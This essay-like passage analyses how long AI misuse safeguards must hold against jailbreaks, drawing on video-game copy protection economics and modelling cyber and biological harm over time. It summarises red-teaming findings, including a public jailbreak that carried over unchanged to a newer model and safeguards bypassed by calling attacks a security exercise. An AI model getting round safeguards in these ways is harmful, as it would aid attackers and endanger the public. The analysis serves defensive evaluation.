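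The same arithmetic applies to promises about calendar time. To show with 95% confidence, from testing alone, that 500 people attacking around the clock would need at least 30 days (720 hours) on average to get past its safeguards, a developer would need 3 × 500 × 720 = 1,080,000 hours of testing in which nothing was found. That is more than 600 times Anthropic's 1,700 hours. The developer would therefore need some other reason to believe the promise, such as an argument about why the safeguards are hard to get past.

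FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 comes from the same rule, applied to candidates instead of hours. If none of 1,000 random candidates is universal, then with 95% confidence no more than about 3 in 1,000 candidates of that kind are. Timm and colleagues calculated a minimum cost from this share and the price of testing a candidate. They write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least that much. This is a little too strong, because the calculation gives a minimum for the average cost, and some attackers will get lucky and spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending a tenth of it. The figure also applies only to attackers who search the way FAR.AI did. The institute's experts searched differently, so the figure sets no minimum on what a jailbreak would cost them.

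### Three assumptions behind the 40 minutes

The estimate of 40 minutes assumes that the rate stays constant, that attackers succeed or fail independently of one another, and that they are all equally skilled. None of these assumptions is quite true of jailbreaking, and some of the resulting errors make the estimate too high while others make it too low.

Computer security researchers addressed the first assumption in the 1990s. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed measuring security the way engineers measure reliability, for example by estimating how long a pump runs before it fails. It suggested replacing time with the effort attackers spend before a breach, since an insecure system can survive for years if nobody attacks it. Its main finding was that the analogy with reliability was plausible but unproven, and it listed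 open questions that researchers would have to answer before using the proposed measure.

For *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson had students attack a real computer system and recorded the effort between breaches. They divided the process into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are still finding out how the system works and seldom succeed. Most breaches happen in the standard phase, when attackers try known methods. In the innovative phase, they have run out of known methods and must invent new ones, so success is rare again. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as expected if breaches occur at a constant rate.

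A constant rate is a reasonable model of people working through known techniques, a phase that FAR.AI's random candidates closely resemble. It is a much worse model of attacks on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the known techniques fail, attackers have to innovate, and the hours they spent on standard methods are a poor predictor of how long that will take.

The learning phase makes the figure of 40 minutes too pessimistic. If every attacker needs at least five hours to understand a new system, 500 of them will find nothing in the first 40 minutes. Over a longer period, the estimate can be too optimistic instead. If 100 bounty participants spent ten hours each, their 1,000 hours would contain no information about what anyone might find in an eleventh hour, and some members of the public will keep going for hundreds of hours.

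Attackers are not independent because they read the same forums. If 500 people start with the same 20 techniques, and the developer has already blocked those techniques, most of their work is repetition and they are equivalent to far fewer than 500 independent attackers. Timm and colleagues allow for this in their cost estimates by discounting jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another. But attackers who talk to each other can also build on partial successes. If someone posts a way past one layer, everyone else can start on the next. Because repetition delays the first jailbreak and cooperation speeds it up, the net effect could be a longer or shorter time to break.

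Differences in skill probably matter most. The bounty's upper bound of 0.003 per hour implies that a single attacker has at most a 3% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in ten hours, but the institute jailbroke Fable 5 within hours. Its experts may have had better access than the bounty's participants or an easier target, since CNAS does not describe the jailbreak they found as universal. But they were also quite likely much more skilled, because the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

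When skill varies this much, a developer can learn very little from the number of attackers. If 499 of the 500 have no chance and one needs six hours on average, the average time to the first break is six hours, and adding another 500 attackers with no chance would not shorten it. A second expert of equal skill, working independently, would halve it to three hours. The time to break therefore depends mostly on the few best attackers who take part, and a bounty may or may not have attracted them.

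Anthropic's total of 1,000 hours would therefore be more useful if the company broke it down by person. Twenty experts spending 50 hours each and 1,000 beginners spending an hour each would produce the same total and the same upper bound, but only the experts' failure would be good evidence that another expert would fail on release day.

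## What copy protection gains by delaying a crack

A safeguard that will eventually fail can still be worth paying for if it fails late enough. Video game publishers have relied on this for decades, since pirates eventually copy most protected games. Researchers now have rough estimates of how much each extra week of protection earns. How well the comparison applies to AI depends on whether delaying a jailbreak also reduces the harm from it.

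### From prevention to delay

A crack is a patch or an altered version of a game that lets people play it without the copy protection. In the early 1980s publishers hoped for uncrackable protection, but hobbyists, many of them teenagers, soon showed that this was unrealistic. Publishers then tried to make cracking more trouble than it was worth. When that proved difficult too, some settled for simple schemes meant to stop people copying disks for their friends, which honest buyers would hardly notice.

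A better reason to use imperfect protection is that games earn much of their money soon after release. Dodd (2001), in *Keeping the Pirates at Bay*, says most games make 30 to 50% of their total sales in the first two months. This shaped the protection he wrote for Insomniac Games, the studio behind the Spyro series on Sony's PlayStation. Crackers broke the 1999 game Spyro 2: Ripto's Rage in a little over a week. For the next game, Spyro: Year of the Dragon, the studio assumed that any protection could be cracked and tried only to slow the crackers down. The crackers took more than two months to produce a working patch for the American version and another month for the European one.

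Spyro 2 had only ordinary copy protection, which checks that the player is using an original disc. Year of the Dragon also used checksums to detect changes to the game. A checksum is a number calculated from a block of data, and it normally changes if the data does. Dodd scattered many overlapping checks through the game, so that a cracker who removed the copy protection would set off another check.

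When a check failed, the game sometimes kept running but quietly took away some of the eggs and gems that players collect to open later levels, so a pirate could play for a while before getting stuck. Dodd had guessed that crackers play a game only until the protection they know about would have appeared, and then release their work. Crackers did release several patches that didn't work. People who used them couldn't tell whether the patch was faulty or they had burned the disc badly, and the crackers apparently spent a long time play-testing before they released the final version.

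Harder protection also attracts crackers, who enjoy a challenge and gain prestige from being first to crack a game that has held out. Paradox, the group that finally cracked Year of the Dragon, thanked the programmers for the interesting protection. But crackers have limited time, so a game that occupies them for weeks also delays cracks of other games.

Two games are a small sample, and Dodd was assessing his own work. He admits that the effect on piracy is "extremely difficult to measure". Still, the second game took roughly eight times as long to crack as the first, on the same console and despite being a high-profile target, and the extra layers of protection are the obvious explanation. Adding them took one programmer three to four weeks, slightly less than 2% of the programming time budgeted for the game.

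### One crack is enough for everyone

Copy protection would be much more effective if every pirate had to crack his own copy. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues explained why most pirates don't have to. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They assumed that a few users, possibly experts, will always manage to put a popular work into a form that others can copy. Everyone else can then download it without any skill.

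A protection scheme can also fail for many works at once. Biddle and colleagues call this problem "break-once, break everywhere". What someone learns from breaking one player works on every other player of the same kind, and therefore on everything those players can open. DVD protection had this weakness. The code for defeating it spread on websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools.

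The damage a crack does also depends on how fast copies spread. According to the paper, even sophisticated protection would be ineffective if copies reached everyone instantly, while weak protection would work very well if people shared only within small, isolated groups. Before the mid-1990s, a copy could take days or weeks to arrive by hand or by post, which gave publishers some extra delay. Fast internet connections have removed most of that delay.

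Vendors responded with renewable protection, which they can update after someone breaks it. On Blu-ray, for example, licensed players hold secret keys, and each disc carries data that approved players use to unlock the film. If one player's keys leak, the organisation that runs the scheme can stop those keys from unlocking later discs. Owners of that player may then need an update to watch new films. Films on older discs remain exposed, and nobody can recall existing copies, so renewal protects future releases far better than past ones.

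PC game publishers do something similar with Denuvo, software they add to a game to make it hard to alter. Techdirt's *Denuvo Strikes Back* recounts how the time crackers needed fell from months to weeks and finally to days. A patch for Mass Effect: Andromeda then added an updated version of Denuvo, which set the crackers back. Pirates could keep the copies they had, but without the patch's improvements to the game. The setback was brief, and by October 2017 crackers were again getting through on the first day, as Schneier (2017) noted in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*.

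### Volckmann's study of Denuvo

The best available estimate of what delay is worth comes from William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina's Institute for Private Capital. His paper in the journal *Entertainment Computing* covers 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and December 2022. Steam doesn't publish sales figures, so he inferred revenue from user reviews and player counts.

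Comparing the revenue of cracked and uncracked games could be misleading. If crackers preferred popular games, cracked games might earn more than uncracked ones even while losing a lot of revenue to piracy. Volckmann therefore looked for anything that predicted how quickly crackers would break a game. According to TechSpot, popularity, price, genre and gameplay did not predict this, as long as cracking groups were interested in the game at all. He then treated the date of a crack as random. On that assumption, if revenue falls further after a crack than it does for comparable games that are still uncracked, piracy is the likely cause.

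WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports an estimate that a game cracked in its release week earns about 20% less in total than it would have with Denuvo intact. The estimated loss falls to about 5% for a crack six weeks after release and is close to zero after twelve weeks.

The 20% is the loss from an early crack. Press accounts also give a figure of 15%, which TechSpot describes as the average share of revenue that Denuvo protected across all the games. heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20%, so the 20% figure appears with two meanings. It also applies these averages to revenue from the first twelve weeks rather than total revenue, but this makes little difference because most games earn so little afterwards. A publisher deciding how long to pay for protection needs the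 estimates by date rather than an average over games.

The study infers sales from reviews and player counts, which would understate the loss if the customers who turn to piracy seldom write reviews. With only 86 games, few can have been cracked in any particular week, so the estimate for each crack date is probably rough. The small sample also makes it hard to show that crack dates are random, because a modest preference among crackers for certain games could easily go unnoticed. Dodd's experience gives some reason to expect such a preference, since he thought a high-profile game would draw skilled crackers quickly. If heavily advertised games attract crackers early and also lose sales quickly for other reasons, Volckmann's estimate of the loss from piracy would include some of that decline.

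His estimates are nevertheless much more credible than the industry's own. TorrentFreak (2018) reported that Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, had counted 355,664 illegal downloads of an unprotected sports game in two weeks and multiplied that number by the retail price to get a "total potential loss". At $60 a copy, that would be about $21 million. This calculation assumes that every downloader would otherwise have paid full price. If one in ten would have, the loss would be $2.1 million.

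### A formula for the value of delay

Volckmann's results have a simple explanation. A crack can only reduce sales that haven't happened yet, so

loss = s × R(t),

where t is the number of weeks between release and the crack, R(t) is the revenue that the game would still have earned after that date, and s is the share of each later week's revenue that piracy takes.

Suppose a game would earn $10 million without piracy, and each week brings in 80% as much as the week before. It earns $2 million in the first week, $1.6 million in the second, and so on, so the revenue still to come after t weeks is $10 million × 0.8^t. If a crack lets piracy take 20% of the remaining revenue, a crack after t weeks loses $2 million × 0.8^t.

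| Date of crack | Revenue still to come | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Release day | $10.0 million | $2.0 million |
| After 1 week | $8.0 million | $1.6 million |
| After 3 weeks | $5.1 million | $1.0 million |
| After 6 weeks | $2.6 million | $0.5 million |
| After 12 weeks | $0.7 million | $0.1 million |

These losses are 20% of total revenue for a crack on release day, 5.2% after six weeks and 1.4% after twelve, close to what Volckmann found. The match isn't strong support for the formula, because the weekly decline in the example was chosen to fit his estimates, but it does show that a simple explanation could account for his results. Piracy could be just as tempting in the twelfth week as in the first and do little damage because few sales are left to lose.

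Early weeks of protection are therefore worth far more than late ones. In the example, protection saves $400,000 in the first week and about $27,000 in the thirteenth. A little over three weeks of protection prevents half of the loss, and seven weeks prevents nearly four-fifths. The protected window, the period in which keeping a safeguard unbroken prevents most of the loss, lasts only weeks for this game.

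The longer a game keeps selling steadily, the longer a delayed crack can protect its revenue. About half of Spyro 2's sales up to December 2000 came in its first two months, which corresponds to a decline of roughly 8% a week. If Year of the Dragon followed the same pattern and piracy took 20% of sales after the crack, then delaying the crack from one week to nine would have saved about 9% of the game's revenue. The real figure was probably lower, because PlayStation owners generally needed a modified console to play copied discs. Even a saving of 1 or 2% would have been a good return on a month of one programmer's time.

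The formula leaves out anyone who changes plans because they expect a crack. Dodd thought many pirates would buy a game they wanted rather than wait two or three months for a free copy. Far fewer would buy it if they expected to wait only a week, so a short delay could save less than the table suggests.

### What paying customers lose

Copy protection gives paying customers nothing and can make the game worse for them. Dodd considered running the disc check repeatedly during play, which would have made Year of the Dragon harder to crack, but each check would have made players wait about ten seconds. He worried most about false alarms, which would sabotage the game for someone who had paid for it. Testers had to visit every place that could trigger the protection and wait to see whether it went off.

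Denuvo needs to contact a server from time to time. *Guideline for the Production of Digital Rights Management (DRM)* (2023) cites an earlier study that describes buyers having to log in every few days to prove that their games are genuine. The same study reports that some legitimate owners of Batman: Arkham Knight couldn't play because their computers failed to reach the server, a problem that pirates with a cracked copy would not have had.

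Many players also believe that Denuvo slows games down. McNally (2026) observes in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* that research has supported both sides, depending on who did it. Outlook Respawn describes comparisons by players in which a cracked version of Resident Evil Requiem ran more smoothly than the version on sale. These players are hardly neutral, but even a false belief can reduce a publisher's sales. RSM's *PC-Spiele werden wegen Denuvo-Einsatz abgewertet* mentions a study from the Rotterdam School of Management suggesting that games with Denuvo get worse ratings than games without it.

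Biddle and colleagues argued in 2002 that a song with restrictions is strictly less attractive than the same song without them, so a seller who competes with free copies will probably earn more by dropping the protection and offering convenience and a low price. Volckmann's estimates suggest that they overstated this for new games, at least while crackers need several weeks. But he compared protected games with one another, so his 20% is what a publisher loses when Denuvo fails, not what it gains by using Denuvo. To find the gain, a publisher would have to subtract Denuvo's fees and the sales it loses to people who refuse to buy protected games.

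These costs set a minimum useful delay. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that protecting the $10 million game costs $100,000 in fees and drives away customers worth $200,000. Denuvo then has to delay a crack by about five days to save the $300,000 needed to break even. A one-day delay saves only about $63,000, or somewhat more if sales are concentrated on launch day. When crackers got through within a day in 2017, M. Welinder commented on Schneier's blog that this made Denuvo "commercially useless", and on these numbers he was right.

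The costs also continue after the benefit has gone. McNally explains that publishers pay more the longer Denuvo stays active, and that they often remove it quietly after a couple of months. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that Volckmann similarly sees "little justification" for keeping it longer than three months.

### Denuvo in 2025 and 2026

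For most of 2025, Denuvo gave publishers the delay they paid for. According to Tech2Geek (2026), Assassin's Creed Shadows held out for nearly a year, several times as long as Volckmann's twelve weeks. But at the end of 2025, pirates developed a new kind of bypass, which lets a game run with Denuvo still inside it and takes much less work than a crack. By early 2026, TechSpot was reporting bypasses of major games within hours of release. Pirates were playing Pragmata a day before its release according to DSOGaming, and two days before according to Outlook Respawn.

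| Game | How long Denuvo held |
|---|---|
| Assassin's Creed Shadows (2025) | Nearly a year |
| Resident Evil Requiem (2026) | Hours until a bypass, weeks until a crack |
| Crimson Desert (2026) | Hours |
| Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection (2026) | A few days |
| Pragmata (2026) | Broken before release |

The Mega Man collection apparently lasted longer because it had a tougher version of Denuvo, so updating the protection still delayed cracks a little. Irdeto promised a proper countermeasure that would not affect performance, and it also went to court. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38 in September 2026, and that voices38 replied that "everything will continue as normal". Later that month, Tagliaferri's *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* (2026) reported that DenuvOwO,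 a group behind many of the bypasses, had shut down, although cracks by others continued.

A bypass on release day seems to weaken the case for buying Denuvo, since R(t) is then the game's entire revenue. HotHardware notes that publishers had valued Denuvo for protecting the launch window, and McNally asks why anybody would still need a subscription to something that voices38 can defeat at will. But the loss also depends on s, and the bypasses require users to switch off some of Windows's security features, which McNally calls "a potential big risk". VGC reports that some players prefer to wait for an ordinary crack.

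That reluctance could be worth a lot of money. Suppose pirates bypass the $10 million game's protection on release day, but so few people accept the risk that the game loses only 5% of its revenue instead of 20%. An ordinary crack follows after six weeks and raises the loss to 20% of revenue from then on. The game loses about $370,000 in the first six weeks and $520,000 afterwards, or roughly $0.9 million in total, compared with $2 million without Denuvo. The protection would still have saved about $1.1 million despite failing on the first day. However, nobody has measured how many people the risk deters, and the saving will shrink if the bypasses become safer.

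At least one publisher still thought Denuvo was worth having after release-day bypasses had become common. IO Interactive added it to 007 First Light only days before the game's release in May 2026, after customers had already preordered. TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026) reported its removal two months later. Publishers were removing Denuvo on a similar schedule when it still worked, so the removal doesn't necessarily mean that IO Interactive had lost confidence in it.

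Tomb Raider: Legacy of Atlantis may be a better sign that publishers doubt the value of copy protection. Marczewski (*Tomb Raider*, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the mention of Denuvo had disappeared from the game's Steam page before release. If the game launches without Denuvo, the publisher will have given up protection in the weeks when it is worth most. The developers had not given a reason, but it could be the bypasses, the cost or complaints from players.

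## What a delay protects when the loss is harm

Copy protection can fail after three months without costing a game publisher much, because most people who want the game have already bought it. But a language model that can find serious software flaws on release day can still find them a year later. A short delay to a jailbreak therefore prevents a large share of the harm only if something outside the model changes soon. For example, attackers might become able to get the same help elsewhere, or defenders might fix the flaws that attackers would have used.

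### From weekly revenue to weekly harm

A crack costs a publisher a share of the revenue that the game had still to earn. For AI misuse, the corresponding formula adds up expected harm week by week:

loss = h(t) + h(t + 1) + h(t + 2) + …

Here t is the number of weeks between release and the jailbreak, and h(w) is the harm that attackers would on average do in week w with the jailbreak, minus what they would do without it. Two things can make h(w) fall, so it helps to write it as

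h(w) = h(0) × A(w) × V(w).

A(w) is the share of the model's original uplift that remains. Uplift is how much the model raises an attacker's chance of causing harm above what other available tools allow. V(w) is the share of the original weak points that defenders have not yet closed. Both start at 1, and if they stayed there, the hundredth week of protection would be worth as much as the first.

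A(w) reaches zero in Anthropic's Log4Shell example. A jailbreak that leads a model to this old software flaw would have been severe in 2021 but rates zero today. On the company's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, a zero for uplift ends the scoring, regardless of how broad the jailbreak is or how easily people can use it.

The rating falls because the jailbreak has become unnecessary. Log4Shell is still harmful. Scanners detect the flaw but don't repair it, so attackers can still break into a machine whose owner never installed the fix. In the formula, A(w) is zero and V(w) is nonzero.

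Anthropic applies the same reasoning to what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It wants them to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. If those models can also find a flaw, Anthropic treats finding it as low-risk, though it still blocks much of this work as a precaution. Some requests therefore no longer need blocking once other widely available models can find the same flaws.

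### How quickly other models catch up

Evaluators measure the lag of open-weight models by finding the closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) that first reached a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute did this for cyber capability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI, its American counterpart, did the same in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The latest cyber figure, from October 2026, comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and appears in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI also estimates the lag in overall capability in *Open-weight models*. The Chinese company Z.ai makes the GLM models in the table.

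| Evaluator | Open-weight models | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Releases from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
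| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The institute's range for GLM-5.2 comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the model matched closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

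Epoch AI's later figure is longer, but it comes from different tests, so the lag hasn't necessarily grown. It may have grown, since closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and the institute warned that GLM-5.2's results didn't show whether open-weight models would soon repeat it. The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Presumably some developers tune their models to the public tests, in which case the figure from private tests is closer to the truth.

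The closed model at the centre of the April jump was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws and build working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in late September that similarly capable models "have now arrived". However, if Epoch AI counts its lag from GLM-5.3's release in August, GLM-5.3 is level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. It may be able to do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less well. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in describing the model as dangerous. Six months is a reasonable round figure for the lag in cyber capability, give or take a month or two.

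There is much less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports secondhand that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both cyber and biological tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received.

An attacker may not have to wait for an open-weight model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports FAR.AI's finding that the cost of breaking four leading hosted models varied more than hundredfold, so someone who can't break Fable 5 could try Grok 4.5. Breaking Grok 4.5 would end the protected window early for any task it can do well enough.

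Price matters too. A long run on the institute's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

When another model catches up, the jailbreak adds less harm because attackers no longer need it. A(w) therefore falls, but nobody is any safer. A delay makes the public safer in the long run only if defenders use the extra time.

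### What defenders do with a head start

Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to about 200 vetted organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, for defensive work only, through a programme called Project Glasswing. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May, including one that was 27 years old. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

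Fable 5, a public version of the model with extra safeguards, followed in June, so defenders had about two months before the public could try to jailbreak it. If the classifiers then withstood jailbreaks, the head start lasted until GLM-5.3 came out in August. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. For Astra, it planned to give advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders.

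Finding a flaw protects users only after a developer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the time between those two steps. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before they reach users, so an attacker can read a fix and work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 used only information that was public at the time to build attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

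The experiment cost more than this suggests, since Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, mostly on preparation. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Still, a programme that produces hundreds of fixes gives attackers hundreds of hints. Mozilla's engineers explain in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that they ordinarily keep detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

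Defenders can also run out of staff. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical disclosures called "Black October" and cites a report that cyberattack responders were under strain. He reads this as the system working, and expects the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off.

Z.ai objects to who gets the head start. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, it believes small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, not just the customers of a few closed-model companies. This is a fair criticism. Glasswing protects everyone who uses Firefox, because Mozilla took part, but it does little for people who depend on obscure software that none of its members examined. Releasing the weights to everyone solves that problem, but it also gives attackers the same tool on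 the same day.

### A cyber capability and a biological one

The following two cases use invented numbers to show how much the shape of the harm curve matters.

The cyber case assumes that:

- C1: a jailbreak on release day would cause $1 million of expected harm in the first week;
- C2: defenders close 5% of the remaining weak points each week;
- C3: a freely available model matches the capability after 26 weeks, and the jailbreak adds nothing from then on.

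The biological case assumes that:

- B1: while a jailbreak works, it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people;
- B2: for ten years, no other tool offers the same help and no defence improves.

B1 implies 1,000 expected deaths a year, or about 19 a week.

| Date of jailbreak | Cyber harm still to come | Share prevented | Expected deaths still to come | Share prevented |
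|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release day | $14.7 million | 0% | 10,000 | 0% |
| After 1 week | $13.7 million | 7% | 9,981 | 0.2% |
| After 4 weeks | $11.0 million | 25% | 9,923 | 0.8% |
| After 13 weeks | $5.0 million | 66% | 9,750 | 2.5% |
| After 26 weeks | None | 100% | 9,500 | 5% |

In the cyber case, about nine weeks of protection prevent half of the harm, compared with three weeks for the imaginary game. In the biological case, it takes five years. A single week of protection there still prevents 19 expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of work. But a developer couldn't argue that its safeguards only need to survive the early weeks, because the window they have to protect lasts the whole ten years.

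Of these assumptions, C3, the six-month lag, has the best evidence. With a four-month lag, 13 weeks of protection would prevent 84% of the harm, though the total would be smaller. With a seven-month lag, it would prevent 62% of a larger total. Nobody has measured the 5% in C2, which may matter more than the lag.

Some attackers can wait, like the pirates who would rather wait for a crack than buy the game. Suppose they exploit whatever weak points remain when they first get the capability, whether from the jailbreak or from an open-weight model in week 26. If defenders fix nothing, blocking the jailbreak for six months merely postpones the attacks. If defenders close 5% of the remaining weak points each week, 26% are left by week 26, and the delay has prevented 74% of the harm.

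B2 probably understates both how well defences will work and how much other tools will help attackers. SaferAI's result suggests that open-weight models could match a closed model's biological capability within months. A jailbreak of the developer's model would then add nothing, and its column in the table would reach zero, as the cyber column does. Yet the public would be in more danger than before, because anyone could get the same help without a jailbreak, and nobody can patch the human body the way Mozilla patches Firefox.

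### Where the comparison with games fails

The comparison is too pessimistic about hosted models in one important way, because their developers, unlike the publisher of a cracked game, can block a jailbreak after someone finds it. If an attacker in the cyber case finds a jailbreak on release day and the developer blocks it a week later, the loss is $1 million instead of $14.7 million. A release-day jailbreak is therefore less damning than a release-day crack, provided that the developer responds quickly.

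Attackers who lose the jailbreak keep any answers they have saved, which that calculation ignores. A working exploit remains useful until the fix reaches the target, and accurate instructions for making a pathogen could remain useful indefinitely. In the biological case, a one-week jailbreak would cause about 19 expected deaths if attackers kept nothing. If everyone who would ever attempt an attack got complete instructions during that week, the expected deaths would be 10,000, because blocking the jailbreak would save nobody. The actual number depends on how much help an attacker needs from the model after the first week, for example when an experiment goes wrong.

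Slowing the spread of a jailbreak is also much less reassuring than slowing the spread of a cracked game. A publisher's lost sales add up gradually and stay small until many people have the crack, but one person who keeps a jailbreak secret could cause a catastrophe with a single attack.

This also makes the harm curve very hard to estimate. Volckmann could compare the revenue of 86 games, but under B1 there is about a 99% chance that ten years would pass without an attack. A developer whose biological safeguards had failed completely would then have the same record as one whose safeguards had held. The figure of 10,000 expected deaths is an average over outcomes that mostly involve no deaths and occasionally involve a million. It is useful for comparing delays, but a developer could not confirm it in time by observing deployment without attacks.

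Finally, a jailbreak may carry over to the next model. It is then available from the start, so t is zero and the developer loses the benefit of any delay. OpenAI tries to prevent this by checking that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing don't work on Astra. If such checks succeed, blocking a jailbreak today also protects future models.

### Open-weight models as cracked copies

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows what can happen when a known jailbreak carries over. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported FAR.AI's results for the model in May 2026. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but the three jailbreaks they tried succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

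One of the three was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It took about 15 minutes of effort and worked on the new model every time, without any changes. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes to develop. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

FAR.AI ran these tests through DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could still block the public jailbreak. Downloaded copies of the model are the closest match in AI to a cracked game, because one person does the skilled work of jailbreaking, everyone else can reuse it, and DeepSeek cannot update the copies people already have.

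In some respects an open-weight model is less protected than a game. A cracker has to defeat Denuvo before anyone can play a free copy, but a developer that releases a model's weights gives people the working model. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and that the developer can't make them run classifiers or monitoring. The date of the first jailbreak therefore hardly matters. Any delay comes before the weights are public, and after that the developer needs an inability argument like the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss.

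Z.ai tried to create such a delay. In August 2026 it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company told reporters it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Fasano and colleagues nevertheless found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Ament and colleagues didn't need those techniques for their Firefox attacks. They described the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's.

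The two weeks may still have helped the partners who had access. At the 5% a week assumed in the cyber case, defenders would close about 10% of the weak points in two weeks and roughly a third in the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

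## From the effort of a break to an estimate of risk

The cyber and biological cases above began with invented rates of harm. A developer that publishes a safety case has to estimate such a rate for its own model and show how it would change if jailbreaking became easier. In their 2025 example safety case, Clymer and colleagues follow a hypothetical developer from the first tests of its safeguards to its response when they fail. The developer mainly claims that its chatbot, with safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a set limit. This claim can still hold after a jailbreak because it allows for some attackers getting some answers.

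### Measuring the effort of misuse

The developer already knows that its chatbot could help someone cause large-scale harm, so it can't make an inability argument. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests covering the steps an attacker would take. Testers then try to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from a version without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against hours worked. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours the testers worked.

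Real bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer lets them keep their accounts and adds hours to their totals each time they would have been banned. A separate team works out how many hours to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for methods that testers can't legally use.

Testing continues after release. The testers can spend months on the task, search social media for other people's jailbreaks, and buy jailbreaks on black markets with as much money as a real attacker might have. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and say the right period depends on how quickly an attacker could do harm.

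### The uplift model

The next step converts hours into harm. Clymer and colleagues model only novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice makes an "attempt" by spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. With or without the chatbot,

expected harm per year = a × D × p,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average harm from a successful one, and p is the chance of success, averaged over the different amounts of time that attackers spend. The uplift is the expected harm with the protected chatbot minus the expected harm with no chatbot. (The paper's formula for the harm with no chatbot contains the chance of success with an unprotected one. This must be a misprint, since the uplift could then never be positive.)

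Safeguards reduce p by using up the attacker's time:

p_protected(t + E) = p_unprotected(t).

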